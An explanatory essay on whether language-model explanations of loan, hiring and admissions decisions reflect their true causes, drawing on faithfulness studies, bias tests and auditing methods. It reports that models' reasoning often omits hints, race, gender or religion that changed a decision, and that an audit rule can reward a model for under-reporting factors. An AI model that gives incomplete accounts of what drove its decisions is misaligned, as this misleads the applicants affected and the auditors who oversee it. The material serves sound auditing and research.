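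### How the reasons are produced

Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's file and asks for a decision with reasons. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the decision comes first, the text already contains "Refuse" when the model gets to the reasons, so it continues with something that fits both a refusal and the file. It could cite the applicant's high debts even if her postcode had tipped the probabilities towards "Refuse".

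The bank can instead ask the model to write its reasoning before its decision, which researchers call a chain of thought. The decision then depends partly on the reasoning, but the applicant's postcode can influence the reasoning too, for example by making the model more likely to describe her debts as "heavy" than "manageable". The refusal then follows logically from text that never mentions the postcode. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The bank may be able to read it, but the applicant would normally get only the short explanation in the final answer.

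According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), language models' explanations of their own decisions are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. As with LIME, a company could rerun the model until it produces reasons the company likes.

### Testing whether the reasons mention the cause

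Researchers can test stated reasons without looking inside the model. They change one input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges that input. *CRoS* (2026) describes a common version, in which researchers take questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The score is

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

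If the hint changes 40 of 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 160 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by planting misleading cues in difficult reasoning questions. For instance, they attributed an answer to an expert, or reordered the options so that the correct answer was in the same position in every worked example. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the answer that the reordering favoured. The models never mentioned the reordering in their explanations, and gave detailed arguments even for wrong answers.

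In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models academic and graduate-level science questions with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not a sign that it is complete.

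*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types of hint to test 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The highest rate is far above the 2025 figures, but scoring methods may account for part of any difference between studies. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

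Young also found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A refused applicant who receives only the final answer could therefore miss a reason that the bank can read in its own records.

How information reaches a model also affects whether it appears in the model's reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's views, such as being liberal or conservative, and then asked about a related issue. They counted how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to those views. For all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the cue came from a tool, such as a document search, than when it was in the user's message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also appeared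 less often when the models had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails.

A low rate matters most if the model often follows the cue. The share of all cases in which it does so without a record is

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it).

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records this in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without the reasoning recording it. Gema and colleagues studied opinions rather than credit, but a lender's model would also work mainly from retrieved files and would have to infer ethnicity from names and addresses.

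Neither 2026 study tested the leading closed models, so their current rates are unclear. Planted hints are also artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work that found unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the test to job applications. They took real IT résumés, changed only the names and other signals of race and gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

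With short, generic prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men.

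When the prompt described Meta's culture, three leading models of the time showed gaps of 6 to 9 points between Black and white candidates if they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap if they had to reason first. The gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Asking for reasoning first can therefore improve a decision, but an employer can't count on it.

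The researchers then searched the written justifications for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. If the model mentioned race or gender in 5% of such cases, the chance of finding no mention in 63 independent cases would be about 4% (0.95⁶³).

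Removing the names wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because some models also favoured candidates whose anonymised résumés mentioned an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over candidates with links to Georgetown or Emory. The strongest evidence that race itself was involved comes from the internal activity of four open models. When the researchers shifted the patterns that distinguish the groups to a neutral midpoint, the gaps fell to below 2.5 points, including those that came from the colleges. The experiment covered only IT résumés, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the size of the gap in real recruitment could be quite different.

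Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance which characteristics to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. A language model reads a few applications, suggests characteristics that might affect the decision, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one characteristic. The software then counts the applications that succeed in only one version. If the characteristic has no effect, these successes should be split about evenly between the two versions. A large imbalance is evidence that the characteristic influences the decision. It counts as unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision differs between versions.

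They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unmentioned effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These are some of them:

| Model | Decision | Version that did better | Difference in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Job interview | Female candidate | 2.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | Job interview | Candidate who speaks Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Application in a formal tone | 4.4 points |
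| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Applicant of a minority religion | 3.7 points |
| QwQ-32B | University place | Female applicant | 6.0 points |

The religion test shows how a characteristic can affect the reasoning without appearing in it. Two versions of a loan application had identical finances and differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in its reasoning for one version, but wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the loan decisions that changed with religion.

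About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some of them may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The counting rule is also weak because it counts a demographic detail as mentioned even when the model's reasoning labels it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often included such details with the label "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This makes the reasoning look more transparent, but the label doesn't prove that the detail had no influence.

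Other studies find that models disadvantage different groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also reports an advantage for female and Black candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, though those versions also contained more stereotypically male descriptions, such as "technical" instead of "understanding". An employer that checked only who gets interviews could conclude that a model favours women and miss that it estimates lower salaries for them.

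### Reasons for refusing a mortgage

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models give for refusing mortgages, using 8,373 real American applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models received each application twice, once with figures for its actual area and once with figures for a mostly white area in the same city region with a similar income level. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. The models had to approve or refuse each application, and to pick reasons for a refusal from the nine codes that American lenders use in official reports.

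Three of the four models refused the minority-area versions significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York. The fourth, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. The table covers only applications that a model refused in both versions.

| Model | Reason | Areas compared with white areas | Minority-area version | White-area version |
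|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Credit history | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Incomplete application | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Other | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The credit-history row shows a problem unrelated to race. The models received no information about anyone's credit history, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave it as a reason in about half of these refusals, even for white areas. A lender that passed this reason on to applicants would be citing a factor it had never examined.

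"Other" gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute, and Agarwal and colleagues think it comes close to violating the American rule that reasons must be specific. But none of the nine codes mentions the neighbourhood, so if it influenced a refusal, "Other" was the only code that could include it. Similarly, employees at the student lender Earnest allegedly chose a wrong reason because the right one wasn't among the options. A fairer test would let the models state reasons in their own words.

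Telling the models to comply with fair-lending law didn't reliably help. Agarwal and colleagues compared prompts with and without this instruction in 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. The models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for the minority area in 20 combinations without the instruction and in 35 with it. A lender could point to such a prompt as proof of good faith while its letters became vaguer.

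These results probably exaggerate what would happen at a real lender. The prompts stated the area's minority share but left out the credit score and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The researchers also used a prompt format that the models weren't trained on, and a lender would more likely choose a larger model.

### Why checks shouldn't depend on the stated reasons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that auditors reward a model for leaving out inputs when they start by testing the ones it reports as important. Starting there seems sensible because an auditor can't test every input behind every decision.

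In their scheme, the model gives each factor a number p between 0 and 1 for its influence on the answer. The true influence Δ is the share of replacements of that factor that would change the answer. The auditor estimates Δ from n trials, and the model loses the squared difference between its number and the estimate. On average, the loss for a checked factor is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The first term penalizes a false report. The second comes from the auditor's imprecision and applies even to a truthful report. With three trials, the auditor's estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 is always penalized.

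Suppose changing the applicant's debts would change the decision 90% of the time, and changing her postcode would change it 50% of the time. The auditor can check one factor per decision and picks it in proportion to the reported numbers, so if the model reports truthfully, the auditor checks debts 64% of the time and the postcode 36% of the time. With three trials, a truthful model loses 0.9 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.03 on average when the auditor checks debts and 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.083 when the auditor checks the postcode, so its overall average loss is 0.64 × 0.03 + 0.36 × 0.083 ≈ 0.049. If the model reports debts truthfully but reports 0 for the postcode, the auditor always checks debts, and the average loss falls to 0.03. If it reports 0 for both, the auditor checks nothing and the loss is 0.

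The remedy is to reserve some checks for factors picked at random, regardless of what the model reports. The table shows the average loss when different shares of the checks are random.

| Report | No random checks | 10% random | 20% random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: debts 0.9, postcode 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Postcode left out: debts 0.9, postcode 0 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.182 |
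| Nothing reported: both 0 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.587 |

When 10% of the checks are random, reporting the truth already does better than reporting nothing. Leaving out only the postcode still does slightly better than the truth, until the random share reaches about 13%. This fits the theory, since Zhang and colleagues prove that a small random share makes the truth better than reporting nothing, but not that it makes the truth better than every partial omission. Their proof that the exact truth is the best possible report covers only the case where all checks are random.

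In the researchers' simulations, about 98% of a perfectly self-interested agent's reports were truthful when 10% were checked at random. To calculate what such an agent would report, the researchers first measured how much each factor influenced five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered social bias, school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. When the checks depended on what the agent reported, it reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence although they had some. Paying a bonus for each reported factor didn't solve this, because the agent then exaggerated factors that didn't matter.

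The real models were less strategic. They nearly always picked the most profitable report when the prompt listed each option's expected reward, which mainly shows that they can find the highest number in a list. They responded much more weakly when the prompt described only the checking rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices moved in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a settled strategy.

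Models also leave factors out of their stated reasons when nobody rewards them for doing so. On the social-bias questions, the models often reported a lower weight for identity than it actually had. In one question, Helen did badly on the mathematics part of an engineering interview, while John did well and got the job. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at mathematics and reported a weight of 0 for identity, but swapping the identities changed the answer. The report was therefore wrong about what the answer depended on, and an auditor who relied on it would not have tested identity. The change doesn't prove bias, since the swap may also have changed which answer was correct.

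A regulator that checks only the reasons in a bank's refusal letters can miss other causes in the same way. If the letter mentions debts, the regulator confirms that debts mattered but never tests whether a different postcode would have changed the decision. If the regulator tested factors at random, it would eventually test the postcode, but changing one factor at a time can still miss a cause when two factors are each enough for a refusal.

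### What stated reasoning can still show

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests make stated reasoning look less faithful than it is. They say the tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful, even though any short text must leave out most of what happens in a model. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting the models generate more text raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

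This is a good defence of reasoning as a research tool, but it helps a refused applicant less. If her debts and her ethnicity both affected the decision and the explanation mentions only her debts, she doesn't learn the fact she could sue over, whether researchers call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also provides direct evidence that the explanations carry information. It tested whether a second model could predict a language model's answers better after reading that model's explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. For example, if the second model predicted 70 of 100 new cases correctly without the explanations, it would predict about 80 correctly with them. That is useful to a developer, but about 20 predictions would still be wrong, and they might include the cases that involve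 race.

Whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful seems to depend on the type of task. Earlier studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a long calculation. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening résumés is different, because a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision. If they are right, stated reasons are least reliable for the kind of decision where the law most often requires them.

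An auditor should therefore give more weight to the mention of a factor than to its omission. In the admissions test, Grok's reasoning included the claim that an applicant "adds diversity value". A university that found this in its records would have a strong reason to investigate, but it could conclude very little from the absence of such a claim.

### The company's decision to rely on the text

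A model's leaving race out of its reasons doesn't show that anyone wanted to hide it. Karvonen and Marks explicitly told the models not to discriminate and still found gaps that the reasoning didn't mention. All these experiments simulate employers and lenders, so they don't show that any company has sent applicants misleading reasons from a language model.

A company decides whether to present a language model's text as its official reasons. American lenders must describe the factors they actually considered, and European companies must describe the procedure they "actually applied". A fluent paragraph is not evidence of either. Agarwal and colleagues ask who should be accountable when a lender relies on another company's model. American lenders must already give accurate reasons even if they bought the score elsewhere, and it would be odd if buying the explanation as well relieved them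 of that duty.

A company that has never tested its model may honestly believe the reasons the model gives. But not knowing is a weak excuse when the test requires only copies of old applications with one detail changed. Once the company has run this test and seen what the reasons leave out, it can no longer claim the omission is accidental.

A lender could also let a points table make the decision and use the language model only to put the table's reasons into plain English. Somebody would still have to check the wording, but they could check it against the table's calculation.

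## Audits that do not rely on the company's own explanation

An auditor who distrusts a bank's refusal letters can ignore them and test the bank's decisions. In matched-pair testing, two applicants who differ in only one attribute, such as race, apply for the same thing, and the auditor compares the outcomes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour economics. In the best-known study, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job adverts with matched fictitious applications, gave the applicants typically white or Black names, and compared how often employers called back.

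Regulators can use paired testing too. The CFPB (2024) and the US Department of Justice tested how large banks treated Black and white small business owners by sending pairs of testers to 50 branches in Virginia and New York. The CFPB gave the Black testers slightly better finances on paper. Bank staff expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). Refusal letters would not have shown this difference, because banks don't send them to people they discourage from applying.

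### How many pairs an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor sends a lender pairs of applications with identical finances, one under a typically white name and one under a typically Black name. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the lender approves only the white applicant, and c the number in which it approves only the Black applicant. The gap in approval rates and its standard error are

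gap = (b − c) / n, standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap.

| Pairs | Only white applicant approved | Only Black applicant approved | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 points | −2.5 to 12.5 points |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 5 points | 1.2 to 8.8 points |
| 1,600 | 160 | 80 | 5 points | 3.1 to 6.9 points |

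With 100 pairs, the auditor can't rule out that the lender treats both groups alike. The CFPB's 50 pairs were enough to detect a gap of 17 points but probably too few to detect a gap of 5.

An auditor can learn which group the lender favours only from pairs that get different decisions. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, an auditor needs about 30 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-to-one imbalance. A set of 50 pairs contains that many only if at least 60% of them get different decisions.

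Large samples are much easier to collect when software makes the decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) built 24,024 Black–white pairs from 6,006 job adverts, far more than anyone could test by visiting branches. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, a single pair with different outcomes proves that the name can change a decision, and the interval only describes how often this happens.

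Auditors' own choices can also affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) finds that a test's design can influence a language model's measured bias about as much as the model's actual bias does. Its researchers also disclose that they enlarged one sample after seeing the first estimate. An auditor who did this without disclosing it, and stopped when the result looked right, would be manipulating the result, as auditors accuse companies of doing.

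### What matched pairs miss

The auditor only needs to submit applications, but applying for a bank loan is harder than answering a job advert because an invented borrower has no credit history. The auditor therefore usually needs the bank or a regulator to provide query access.

A matched pair also tests only the attribute that the auditor changed. If the model penalises a postcode where many Black people live, changing the name has no effect. A system can also treat matched applicants identically and still be unfair because of what it is designed to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Predicting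 need more directly would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test that changed only a patient's recorded race might not have detected this problem.

Records of real decisions can reveal such patterns. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black applicants were for positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to count as adverse impact on that group under American employment standards. Earlier research had pooled all the vendor's data and found little adverse impact, because the differences between positions cancelled out. Unlike matched pairs, such records don't show which input caused the difference.

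### The bouncer problem

A refused applicant has only the decision on her own application and the letter she received. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone whom a nightclub bouncer turns away because of their skin colour while giving another reason.

In one example, a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. The club's software refuses a disguised man of 62, then removes the age test from a copy of its rules and generates an explanation from that copy: "We don't let in people in disguise." A disguised woman of 49 gets in, and the software can generate the explanation that the club admits people in disguise. Each explanation is consistent with what the guest who receives it knows.

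Nobody can expose such a lie from one decision and one explanation, because there is always a rule that uses only permitted inputs and gives the guest the same result. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules on those inputs do so, since every rule that would refuse the guest has an opposite that would admit them. The club can present any rule in that half as the real one.

Two people can expose a company's false claim that its model ignores forbidden inputs by comparing their own inputs and decisions. If they match on every permitted input but got different decisions, they form what Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) call an incoherent pair. Only a model that uses forbidden inputs can produce such a pair, and every model that uses them has at least one somewhere among its possible inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan also note that the decisions alone are enough to find a pair, so the search is a form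 of matched-pair testing. The explanations only show which of the company's statements was false.

To estimate how long a search might take, they trained 30 neural networks on a German credit dataset. They took 50 applicants and replaced each one's employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status with those of the other 49. Replacing all four attributes changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, but replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the number of random pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one is

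ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p),

which gives 107 pairs for all four attributes and 1,704 for sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan print higher numbers, 160 and 2,555, but these correspond to a 99.9% chance. Finding none would not prove that the model is fair, and a company could block users who send too many queries.

### Comparing many explanations

Applicants could also pool their letters and check each explanation against other people's decisions. Suppose the bank tells one of them that it refuses people with debts over €10,000 and less than a year in their job. If only one applicant in 1,000 fits this description and 500 people pool their letters, the auditor will probably have no one else to test the explanation on.

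*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this problem is general. To estimate how often a company's explanations are inaccurate, an auditor needs a number of cases that grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each explanation covers. That share can shrink very quickly as a model uses more inputs. In an artificial example with d inputs, a simple linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when there are 20 inputs.

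Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations and that the auditor needs more access to the model. This is convincing if the goal is to certify that explanations are accurate, but users can still expose a false one. If a bank says it rejects every applicant with high debts and a new job, one such applicant who was approved proves the explanation false. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg themselves expect such rules to be auditable when the data have few inputs.

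Explanations may also help an auditor who can query the model choose what to test. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. But *XAudit* leaves approximate and incorrect explanations, the kind a dishonest bank would supply, to future research.

### Proving that the bank ran the explanation correctly

Cryptography can stop a bank from using one model to decide and another to explain. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, do this for LIME without revealing the model:

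1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the numbers in its model. The code doesn't reveal the numbers, but the bank can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number. The software combines it with a secret random number that the bank has also committed to, and the result determines which altered copies of her application LIME will test.
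3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did the calculation correctly but reveals nothing else about the model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Because of the shared random number, the bank can't keep rerunning LIME to get a ranking it likes. It also has to fix LIME's settings in advance.

In the tests with neural networks and standard LIME, the bank's computer took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant's computer took 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. This would be practical for a loan, but the networks had two layers of 16 units and the random forests had five or six trees, so the results don't show that the method would work for a model with billions of parameters.

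The proof guarantees that the explanation is LIME's output for the committed model, but the model could still be unfair, and the output could reveal little about the bank's other decisions. The bank could also choose settings that suit it before committing.

A more serious gap, which Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, is that a bank could train a model to discriminate while giving harmless explanations, and every proof would still be valid. They suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model, and *ZKBoost* (2026) has since developed such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used method for building tree models. Such a proof could expose a forbidden training step, but catching a bank that picked a convenient model from thousands would still require the bank to register its search plan in advance.

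### Hiding the test from the company

A company that knows which cases an auditor will check can falsify the answers for those cases without changing the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few false answers this takes. If the audit covers 200 men and 200 women, changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers can hide one percentage point of disparity.

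In one protocol, the auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases. The company records its decision on every case and commits to the answers. The auditor then secretly picks some of the cases and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will check, it would have to falsify many more to be reasonably sure of passing.

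To catch it, the auditor includes some "canaries", cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from using the company's public service. A canary with the wrong answer exposes the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of this for companies that wanted to pass an audit with a limit of half their real gap. These are three of their results, with 50 canaries:

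| Data and groups compared | Real gap | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech detection, language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

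The protocol works best where the gap is large and neither group is small. It barely helps with the hate speech data, where the smaller group makes up 8% of the cases.

The table also somewhat overstates how well hidden audits work, because it assumes that the company removes the whole gap, which is more than it needs to do to meet the limit. By a standard approximation, if the company falsified about 94 answers in the COMPAS audit, it would have an 80% chance of meeting the limit, and the auditor's chance of catching it would fall from 90% to about 75%. If it falsified only 78, it would have roughly even odds of meeting the limit, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it than in the ordinary audit.

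The commitment proves that the company fixed its answers before the auditor retrieved any, but not that the answers came from the model it uses on customers, which only the canaries test. Because the company knows the full candidate set, it could also behave well on those cases and badly on all others. Godinot and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which the auditor runs encrypted cases through the model itself, but it would require far more computation.

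### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that companies should use inherently interpretable models, which would avoid most of these problems. A simple explanation that doesn't always match a complex model is sometimes wrong, and the applicant can't tell when. If the explanation did always match, the company could use it to make decisions and discard the model.

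Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. An algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule replacement that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Models with fewer inputs also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

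Many people assume that readable models are less accurate. Rudin replies that for data with meaningful columns, such as age or income, there is often no significant difference, and that developers who can read a model find mistakes in its data. Recent results partly support this:

- *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each input, with more complex models for heart disease. It scored 0.8430, and four of the leading alternatives scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440.
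- Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, matched the performance of existing large models on 55 datasets with a version that shows how much each past case contributed to a prediction.
- *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network that its developers also describe as interpretable, outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets they tried.

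The heart disease result is the best evidence for Rudin's view, though it covers only one medical task. The model tested on 55 datasets is readable only in its last step. A bank using it could show the applicant which earlier borrowers she was compared with, but not how the network calculated that they were similar. *XNNTab*'s results suggest that the simplest models are sometimes less accurate. A rule requiring "interpretable" models would therefore have to define the word, or companies would choose the definition that required them to change the least.

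A readable model can also discriminate openly or by proxy. The three-rule replacement for COMPAS uses sex, and Rudin acknowledges that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets used in this research. Rudin replies that people can detect and debate bias more easily when they can see the model. This is true of a points table that deducts 12 points for a postcode, because nobody has to prove that the postcode counted. But reading the three rules doesn't show how many Black defendants they would classify as dangerous. An auditor still has to run them on real cases and compare the results by race. A company could also search many readable models for one whose proxies look harmless.

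Companies also have commercial objections to publishing models that people can read. A vendor that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a model that consists of three public rules, and applicants might game a scoring formula they can read. Rudin answers that actions that improve a well-designed credit score should also make someone a better borrower. Her argument works for paying bills on time, but less well for inputs that merely correlate with repayment.

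Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that a decision tree can't replace a language model. This objection is weaker for ordinary loans, where the bank already has most of the facts in a table. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities, to draw conclusions from them. Experts would set the network's structure in advance, and applicants could challenge a particular link in it. The proposal is still a concept, and Leonelli identifies the translation from text into variables as its least certain part. If the language model misreads an applicant's income, the readable network will calculate correctly from the wrong figure.

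### Who could require these measures

Regulators can send matched testers without a company's help, as the CFPB did. Consumer groups can collect letters from volunteers and check them for contradictions. Cryptographic proofs and hidden audits require the company to run special software, so a legislature or regulator would probably have to mandate them. Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can do this.

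Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The reporting requirement is easier to introduce, but a company could put little effort into the interpretable model and report that it failed. Outsiders could expose this only if they had the data to build a better one. A regulator can also act case by case. Massachusetts did this in a settlement that required the student lender Earnest to use interpretable models for underwriting.

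Existing audit rules are less specific. Ragnedda and Ruiu point to New York City, which requires bias audits for some automated hiring tools, and to the EU's AI Act, which provides for conformity assessments and fundamental-rights impact assessments of high-risk systems. NIST, the American standards institute, only encourages organisations to measure and manage their risks. Requiring an assessment doesn't by itself give an outside auditor the right to query the live model or to choose test cases that the company can't recognise.

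Independent researchers often depend on companies for data. Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale, although over 90% of American employers use such algorithms. They think governments may have to intervene before others can do the same.
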